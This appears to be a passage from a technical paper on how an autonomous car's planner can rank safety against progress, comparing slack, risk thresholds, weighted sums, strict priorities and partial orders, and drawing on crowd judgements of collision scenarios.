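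Slack lets the car drive while keeping parking as an option. If the designer permits an extra risk of one in a million per trip, the half-hour drive is allowed. This limit is the same whether the passenger needs to reach a hospital or buy milk, unless the designer makes it depend on the context. A weighted sum would accept more risk for the more valuable trip, but without the limit that slack sets, a sufficiently valuable trip could justify almost any risk. Whether the weighted sum is better therefore depends on how far one trusts the weights.

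With a threshold of one in a million, the planner treats routes with risks of 0.9 and 0.1 in a million as equally safe and takes the faster one, even if it saves only a second. That second then outweighs a ninefold difference in risk, which is the reverse of the original objection. Slack has the same effect on differences within its allowance.

A partial order can leave safety and progress unranked. Staying parked and driving are then both optimal, and so are waiting behind a broken-down van and crossing the line to pass it. Whoever completes the order by ranking the two objectives decides between these options.

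The crowd's judgements support a mixture of these methods. Participants mostly agreed with a strict priority when the choice was between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a vehicle, but unanimously rejected it when the higher-ranked rule was about a slight drift across the road. A designer could therefore rank collisions strictly against each other and put thresholds on the traffic rules below them. The designer would still have to set the acceptable probability of a collision, which participants were not asked about because each video showed one outcome and no probabilities.
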